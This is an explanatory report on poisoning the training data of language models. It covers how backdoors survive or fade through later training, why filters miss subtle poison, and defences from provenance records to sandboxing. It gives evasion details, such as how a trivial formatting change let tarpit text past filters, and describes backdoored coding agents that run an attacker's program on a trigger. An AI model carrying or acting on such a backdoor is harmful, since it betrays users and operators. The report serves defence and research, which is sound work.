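Clean text mixed in with the poison has little effect on a backdoor, but clean training afterwards can weaken or remove it. Souly and colleagues gave Pythia a backdoor that made it switch languages, then continued its original training on clean data, and the backdoor slowly weakened. In one test the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each equal drop took longer than the last. In Llama, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples removed the backdoor almost completely, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The researchers couldn't explain why backdoors that all worked almost perfectly at first faded at different rates depending on how the poison was spaced.

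Clean training can also make a backdoor harder to find. Just after poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly corrected these mistakes, while the response to the real trigger faded more slowly. A tester who didn't know the exact trigger would then have been less likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

The type of later training also matters. In the agents that Hu and colleagues trained, DPO and reinforcement learning barely weakened the backdoor. With the ordinary-text trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning had made the backdoor more effective. Before fine-tuning, the average success rate was 30.2%, probably because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests.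 A developer who tested the model straight after pre-training could have underestimated the problem. Ordinary ability tests would not have revealed the backdoor at any stage, because the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones.

Having another model rewrite the data before training removes some kinds of poison but not others. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed strings designed to make a model produce gibberish or repeat its instructions. But the meaning of about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies survived, because rewriting is meant to preserve what a text says. A false claim on a web page can therefore reach a new model through text that another model wrote, even if the developer never trains on the original page.

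### What nobody knows about frontier models

The largest model that researchers poisoned during pre-training in these experiments had 13 billion parameters. The companies behind the most capable models generally don't publish their training data, so outsiders don't know how much poison is in it or how much the companies filter out.

The 520-billion-parameter model in NIST's taxonomy was trained on 11 trillion tokens. If the fixed-number rule held and 250 poisoned documents were still enough, they would make up roughly one token in 26 million. If the attacker instead had to match the poisoned share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, the attack would take roughly 10,600 documents. Even that number is not out of reach, since the Pravda network's English-language site alone had about 40,000 pages in Common Crawl.

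*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250-document result concerned only gibberish and does not prove that the same dose could make a frontier model steal data. Getting agents to run an attacker's command is closer to a serious attack, but the command was always the same. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant more flexible behaviour, such as inserting a different security flaw into each program an agent edits. They expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, though they base this on three fairly small models. They also note that many developers now add a stage of training on high-quality data between pre-training and fine-tuning, and nobody knows how well poison would survive it.

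Zhang and colleagues propose that developers test this by planting harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, using different amounts of poisoned data, and checking which backdoors still work in the finished model. Outsiders can't run this test because it requires control of both the training data and every later stage of training.

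## What should defenders do at collection, and what must later stages catch?

It makes sense to act against poisoning during training-data collection because the developer controls the data at that point and the damage is hard to undo later. Collection is also the developer's first step, but that alone is not an advantage.

### What an early position is worth

Suppose poisoned documents must pass four stages, and each stage lets through half of the documents that reach it, regardless of how strict the other stages are. Then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625 of them, or one in 16, get through all four. If the developer tightens any one stage so that it lets through a quarter instead of half, the share falls to 0.03125, or one in 32.

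Graf and colleagues used the same multiplication to estimate how many planted comments would reach a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. When they replaced real comments with their own text on saved copies of those pages, 71.9% of it survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the surviving pages passed the filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Multiplying these three rates gives the 0.13% mentioned earlier. Halving any one of them would halve the total, though different parties make the relevant decisions. Website owners decide whether a page takes comments, whoever runs the crawler decides what to capture, and the developer chooses the filters.

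The multiplication is less reliable once an attacker adapts. Someone who looks for comment forms first can skip the 96.6% of pages without one. If every form accepted the comment, about 6,300 comments would get 250 into the data, rather than requiring attempts on 190,000 pages. Stages can also overlap. If two filters remove the same half of the poison, the second adds nothing.

The case for acting early therefore has to depend on other reasons. The developer controls what goes into the training set, but not what strangers publish, and may have little control over how customers use the finished model. One dataset may also feed many models. The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and their Australian, New Zealand and British counterparts warn in their guidance *AI Data Security* (2025) that bad data can compromise both the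 models trained on it and other models built on them. Removing a document is also easy before training and costly afterwards, and months can pass before anyone notices the harm, as with the fake reviews.

The drawback of acting at collection is that the developer has the least evidence then, because the document has had no effect yet. A reader has no reason to suspect an honest review that calls a chair "sturdy as a church pew." By October, when fake reviews are getting past its filter, the company can look for what they have in common.

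Before collection, the developer can do even less. According to *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey that maps ATLAS onto the stages of building and running a model, attackers typically begin with research papers, technical blogs and the victim's own website. MITRE says attackers can do some of the later tailoring offline, which makes it "difficult to mitigate". Graf and colleagues point out that open projects release their sources and filters, so an attacker can test text against the real filters before posting it. A developer could publish less about both, but secrecy also prevents outside researchers from finding the weaknesses, and much of the evidence on filters comes from pipelines that developers chose to publish.

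### Controls on where the data comes from

Refusing data from untrusted sources is the simplest control. NSA recommends using authoritative sources wherever possible and having suppliers certify that they know of nothing compromised in their data. It advises organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it until some infrastructure for establishing trust exists. A hospital that trains on its own scans can follow this advice, but most developers of large language models can't. For example, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, according to Graf and colleagues. Developers who rely on web data can still block known propaganda sites, but they can't block every page that repeats those sites' claims.

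For web-crawled data, NSA considers lists of trusted domains too ad hoc and prefers consensus. A developer might accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites instead of one. This is a sensible defense against someone with one blog, but it is much weaker against the Pravda network, whose 150 sites republish the same material, unless the developer can tell that the sites are part of one network. It would also exclude true information that only one site has published.

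Developers can guard against web addresses that change hands by discarding any download that doesn't match the maintainer's content hash, as both NSA and Vassilev and colleagues recommend. The check is easy to run and precise, and it stops an attacker who buys an expired domain and swaps the pictures. But a match shows only that the file hasn't changed since the maintainer hashed it, so poisoned data that was already there will pass. The check also can't be used on a newly crawled page, which has no trusted earlier version to compare it with. NSA also asks maintainers to periodically download their own lists again and remove or flag anything that has changed.

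Sites that publish snapshots, such as Wikipedia, can make malicious edits harder to time. NSA suggests copying the articles in random order, or freezing edits long enough for someone to review them before release. An English Wikipedia snapshot takes nearly a day, so in random order an edit that lasted an hour would have roughly a one-in-24 chance of being captured. With a predictable schedule, an attacker can estimate when an article will be copied to within half an hour. Neither measure helps if reviewers see nothing wrong with the edit, as with NSA's example of a hidden watermark that looks harmless to a person but affects what a machine learns.

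Most websites have no reviewers. For these, Graf and colleagues propose comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and flagging any page where new user-submitted text has appeared. They didn't test the idea. Popular pages often gain comments, so the developer would need a further way to choose among the flagged pages.

Digital signatures protect data after the developer has it. NSA recommends signing the original dataset, having each person who changes it sign the new version, and checking the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database. In the example of the review filter, this would probably catch an intruder who broke into the company's storage in May and edited the reviews, but not the reviews planted in January, because the company would sign them along with everything else. A bribed employee's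 changes would also have a valid signature, but it would identify the employee.

A provenance record has a similar limit. NSA recommends a ledger that staff can add to but not delete from, showing where each item came from and what has happened to it since. The ledger stops an attack only if the developer uses it to decide what to exclude. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Otherwise, the ledger is mainly useful in recovery, when the developer needs to find everything else that came from the same source.

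Defenders can also limit how much any one contributor can add. Graf and colleagues advise websites to require accounts, restrict how often people can post and flag repetitive comments. WordPress, a program for running websites, accounts for 85.2% of the pages with comments in their sample, and its default settings let people comment without an account. Changing those defaults could protect many sites at once, but that is up to WordPress and its users, not the AI developer. The developer could set its own cap when it builds the dataset. With a limit of ten documents per website, for example, an attacker would need at least 25 sites to plant 250 documents, which would stop a lone blogger but not the Pravda network.

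### What the usual filters catch

Most developers already filter web data to improve its quality. A typical pipeline extracts the main text from each page, identifies the language, removes near-duplicates, and rejects pages that are too short, too repetitive or full of symbols. Some pipelines also use a small model to score how useful each page looks. These steps are meant to remove junk, and recent tests suggest they are poor at removing deliberate errors.

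In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested training-data filters on Poison Fountain, a protest project that feeds corrupted pages to crawlers. They collected 2,000 responses from the live service in August 2026, and three of the researchers checked a sample of 322 by hand. In 68% of the sample, they found a false claim, a programming function that doesn't exist or is used incorrectly, or broken logic. They then ran the code through the filters used to prepare training data for StarCoder2, an open code-writing model. The filters let through 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from public repositories.

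The difference of 1.4 percentage points means that the filters hardly distinguished corrupted code from real code, since code can be tidy and still do the wrong thing. The team also tested text from crawler tarpits, programs that trap crawlers in endless generated pages. Only 16.4% of it survived filtering at first, but 91.9% survived after the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph, which shows that the filters were checking the form of the text rather than its content.

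Deduplication doesn't help much either. It works against an attacker who posts the same text thousands of times, but Poison Fountain generates a new page for each request, and 98% of the responses in the sample were unique. Graf and colleagues tried deduplication on their planted comments, and it made no difference. NSA recommends deduplication mainly to stop repeated documents from skewing what a model learns, which is a better reason to use it.

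Language models may not be reliable at checking the facts that ordinary filters ignore. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as their human reviewers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the human reviewers scored 0.92 with one another, while the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human labels.

So far, little of this material seems to have reached public archives. The researchers found 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl's releases for January to June 2026, of which only 14 came from Poison Fountain. All of them came from three sites that the tools' own developers ran. One tarpit page had reached FineWeb, a public dataset for training language models. The code test also depends on somebody uploading the corrupted code to a code repository, because that is where StarCoder2's data comes from. A program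 that does this already exists.

### Filters for fine-tuning data

Developers can check fine-tuning data more closely because there is less of it, but subtle poison is a problem here too. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested filters on two kinds of poisoned data. The first set contained a crude backdoor with an odd trigger word, and a check for unusual word frequencies and a language model judge each caught every poisoned example. The second set consisted of short, ordinary-looking answers from a model with a hidden preference, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, with every visible sign of that preference removed. Models trained on these answers often picked up the preference, and none of the main filters caught more than 6% of the examples.

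Even that figure overstates how well the filters worked, since they flagged clean text at similar rates. The judge did little better in tests where the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what preference to look for, which no real defender would know. Having another model rewrite every answer weakened the effect in most cases but didn't reliably remove it.

This is a problem for filtering, but the attack is harder to carry out than it sounds. In the main tests, every training example came from the attacker. When the researchers mixed poisoned and clean examples, the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, not the number of them. A developer who draws on several suppliers would therefore be much less exposed than one who buys a whole dataset from one unknown supplier. The researchers didn't test whether people reading the data would notice anything wrong.

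*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a more realistic mixture, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. Several of the filters flagged the most unusual 2% of the data. Flagging 2% at random would catch about two poisoned examples, but most versions of these filters caught none, because the poisoned examples looked like ordinary questions and answers on the subject.

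Strict selection can even make poisoning worse. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) reports that selecting examples for quality quickly removed openly harmful ones but kept nearly all of the subtler poisoned ones. Because selection also discarded most of the clean data, the poisoned examples made up a larger share of what was left.

The NSA's May 2025 guidance recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, if there are few of them, so that the model forgets them. That advice now needs qualifying, because five months later Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor stayed roughly constant as the training data grew. Extra clean data should still help against hidden preferences of the kind Draganov and colleagues planted, but not much against a backdoor. Developers usually won't know which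 kind of attack to expect, so adding clean data shouldn't be their main defence.

### How accurate a filter would have to be

Suppose a developer wants fewer than 250 poisoned documents to get through. The filter must be more accurate the more documents the attacker plants.

| Documents planted | Share the filter must catch |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | More than 75% |
| 10,000 | More than 97.5% |
| 40,000 (about as many as Common Crawl held from Pravda's English-language site) | More than 99.375% |

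The figure of 250 is an experimental result for one simple behaviour, so filtering the poisoned documents down to fewer than 250 doesn't make the model safe.

A stricter filter also wrongly flags more clean documents. If a billion documents include 1,000 planted ones and the filter flags 0.1% of the rest, it flags about a million clean documents. Even if it also catches every planted document, only about one in 1,000 flagged documents is poisoned. Checking every flagged document at a minute each would take one person more than eight years of full-time work.

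The developer could delete the million documents without reviewing them. Losing 0.1% of the dataset matters little if the losses are spread evenly, but they may not be. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for datasets of images and text, warns that filters can remove more from some sources than from others and so change what the remaining data represents. For example, a filter that mistakes an unusual dialect for an anomaly could remove most of the text written in that dialect. *TraceGuard* adds that removing someone's data doesn't prove that they had bad intent.

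These sums also assume a constant catch rate, but an attacker who can run the filter will submit only documents that pass it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a trade-off that limits this advantage slightly. Filters work better when poison makes up a large share of the data, so an attacker who wants a stronger effect generally has to accept a higher risk of detection. The NSA calls filtering web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and doesn't prescribe a method for it.

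### Defences during and after training

A developer can also change how the model learns, for example by splitting the data into separate groups, training a model on each, and taking the majority vote. Vassilev and colleagues list this method among defences with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that, of 100 models, 60 classify an email as spam and 40 as legitimate. Each poisoned document is in only one group, so it can change at most one vote. An attacker would need at least ten poisoned documents, in ten different groups, to produce a tie.

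The guarantee would hold against 250 poisoned documents only if the winning side led by more than 500 votes, so the developer would need more than 500 models, each trained on a small fraction of the data. This might be feasible for a spam filter but hardly for a large language model.

After training, the developer can scan the model for backdoors. Many scanners try to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, they search for a small pattern that makes the model assign almost any picture to the same class. Such a pattern is probably the trigger or something that works like it. Another approach is to train a separate model to tell clean models from backdoored ones, which requires thousands of example models.

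Vassilev and colleagues report that most of these methods were designed for image classifiers with a fixed trigger. Attackers have more triggers to choose from with language models. If a model recognises 50,000 tokens, its trigger could be any of 125 trillion three-token phrases, or it could be a topic or a writing style. In theory, a backdoor also looks the same as any other pattern the model has learned, unless the defender makes some assumption about the attack. Vassilev and colleagues mention early work on finding backdoors in language models by studying their internal workings, but give no success rates.

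Testing the model's behaviour is easier, although ordinary accuracy tests rarely expose a backdoor. The NSA says a sudden, dramatic change in performance is more likely to be an attack, while a gradual one is more likely to be drift, the natural change in the data a system receives. That is a reasonable first guess, but an attack like Nguyen's, which mis-trains a filter a little at a time, would look like drift.

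Draganov and colleagues audited their poisoned models in several ways. With simple questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", they found signs of trouble in every test of a model with a constant hidden preference, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model, so a single warning proves little. An automated auditing program hardly distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. When the preference appeared only after a trigger, direct questioning was much less effective, because the auditors would have had to guess what to mention.

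Which of these checks a defender can run depends on its access to the training data and the model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, sorts defences against poisoning into those used before, during and after training. Those used during and after training need access to the model's internals, and those used after training also need a small set of clean examples. A company that only queries someone else's model over the internet has neither the training data nor the parameters. It can test the model's behaviour and limit what the model may do, but it depends on the supplier for the other defences.

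### Limiting what a poisoned model can do

Vassilev and colleagues advise developers to treat every model as an untrusted component and to design the surrounding application so that a malicious output does little damage. This is the only defence here that doesn't require anyone to find the poison. Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor in a coding agent that makes it download and run a program. If the agent works in an isolated environment with no internet access, the trigger still works, but the download fails. The restriction also limits prompt injection.

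Restricting permissions can't help when the answer itself does the harm. The poisoned review filter needs no special access, because labelling reviews is its job. Restricting a chatbot's tools wouldn't stop it from recommending a particular company or repeating a false claim. In these cases, the operator needs another source of evidence. For instance, the review company could use the age of the reviewer's account as well as the text, or have staff check a random sample of the reviews that the filter passes. Restrictions give partial protection against a coding agent, since isolation would stop it from attacking the developer's own computer but not from writing a security flaw into a program that the developer later releases.

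### Recovering from poisoned data

Suppose that in November the review company notices that many obvious fakes contain the phrase about the church pew. Staff can first check new reviews with the phrase to limit the harm while the company investigates. Next, the company searches the training data and finds the reviews planted in January. If its records show which account posted each review and when the crawler copied it, the company can look up everything else from those accounts, including reviews with a different trigger that nobody has used yet. It then removes the reviews, checks which other models used the same data, retrains the affected models, and tests whether the phrase still works.

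Without provenance records, the company can search only for the phrase it knows about, and even that search may fail. Hu and colleagues cite research showing that a trigger needn't appear in the poisoned text. Vassilev and colleagues describe a technique called poison forensics, which doesn't depend on the wording because it traces the model's bad behaviour back to the training examples responsible. This works only if the developer has kept the training data, so it would be better to exclude suspicious documents from training and keep a copy than to delete them outright.

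Retraining a review filter is cheap, but retraining a large language model from scratch may cost more than the developer is willing to spend. If the poison arrived late in training, the developer can go back to a copy saved before then and continue with clean data, but if it was scattered through the whole dataset, there may be no clean copy. Vassilev and colleagues list two ways to repair a model instead: pruning (removing some of its internal connections) and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning works best when it directly opposes the planted behaviour, as the experiments on language-switching backdoors showed, so the developer has to know what that behaviour is. A test showing that the known trigger no longer works is weak evidence that the model has no other triggers.

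The developer also has to warn others, because a company that fine-tuned the poisoned model may still have the backdoor. If the developer used the model to write training data for newer models, that data is suspect as well. To find out how far the problem has spread, the developer needs a good record of which models and datasets came from which.

### Prevention or containment?

"The Promptware Kill Chain" advises defenders to assume that attackers will gain initial access and to focus on stopping the later stages. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, defenders should limit privilege escalation, constrain reconnaissance, prevent persistence, disrupt command and control, and restrict what an agent may do.

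Poisoned training data gives defenders fewer opportunities of this kind. A backdoor in a model's parameters is persistent as soon as training ends, and it needs no reconnaissance from inside the system or connection to the attacker. Of the five measures, only restricting the agent's actions clearly applies here too. A backdoor is also harder to remove than a malicious email in a retrieval store, which an operator can delete in seconds. Prevention therefore matters more for training data than for the text that a deployed model reads.

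But developers shouldn't expect prevention to succeed. Someone using prompt injection can try again a minute later, whereas someone poisoning training data may have to wait months for the next model. However, the poisoner can make thousands of attempts at once by planting that many documents. A filter that stops 97% of 10,000 poisoned documents still lets 300 through. The promptware paper's assumption that something will get in therefore holds for training data too, even though the paper's remedies mostly don't.

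Hashes, signatures and provenance records are probably a developer's best investment at collection. They cost little compared with retraining, and it is clear what they can and can't show. Filters are useful for quality and against crude attacks, but developers shouldn't rely on them to detect malice. Further spending should depend on what the model does. For an agent, strict limits on its actions probably matter most. The product of a classifier or chatbot is its answers, which leaves less to restrict, so source selection, testing and the ability to retrain quickly matter more.

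MITRE's ATLAS catalogue can help defenders set priorities. Cunningham and Dotter report that recent work on it added more than ten mitigations and a way to sort techniques by MITRE's evidence ratings. A company following those ratings would guard against tampering with its training data before guarding against planted triggers. That order suits most companies, but a developer whose model many others build on has reason to prepare for both.

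| Stage | Control | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Accounts and posting limits on websites | Website owners | Graf and colleagues recommend them but didn't test them |
| Collection | Choosing sources, or requiring agreement between sites | Developer | NSA recommends both; neither reliably stops networks of copied sites |
| Collection | Content hashes | Dataset maintainer and developer | Detect any later change, but not poison in the original |
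| Collection | Random or delayed snapshots | The site that publishes them | Make edits harder to time, but depend on reviewers noticing them |
| Collection | Quality filters and deduplication | Developer | Passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, against 95.0% of real code (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues) |
| Storage | Signatures and provenance records | Developer | Expose tampering and help with recovery, but don't show whether the data is true |
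| Fine-tuning | Word-frequency checks and language-model judges | Developer | Caught all of a crude backdoor, but at most 6% of subtle poison (Draganov and colleagues) |
| Training | Models that vote | Developer | Mathematical guarantee, practical only for small models |
| Before release | Backdoor scanning | Anyone with the parameters | Mostly developed for image classifiers with fixed triggers |
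| Before release | Behavioural tests | Developer or customer | Work best on behaviour that needs no trigger |
| Deployment | Limits on tools and permissions | Operator | Work without finding the poison, but don't stop harmful answers |
| After discovery | Tracing, removal and retraining | Developer | Practical for small models; costly and uncertain for large ones |
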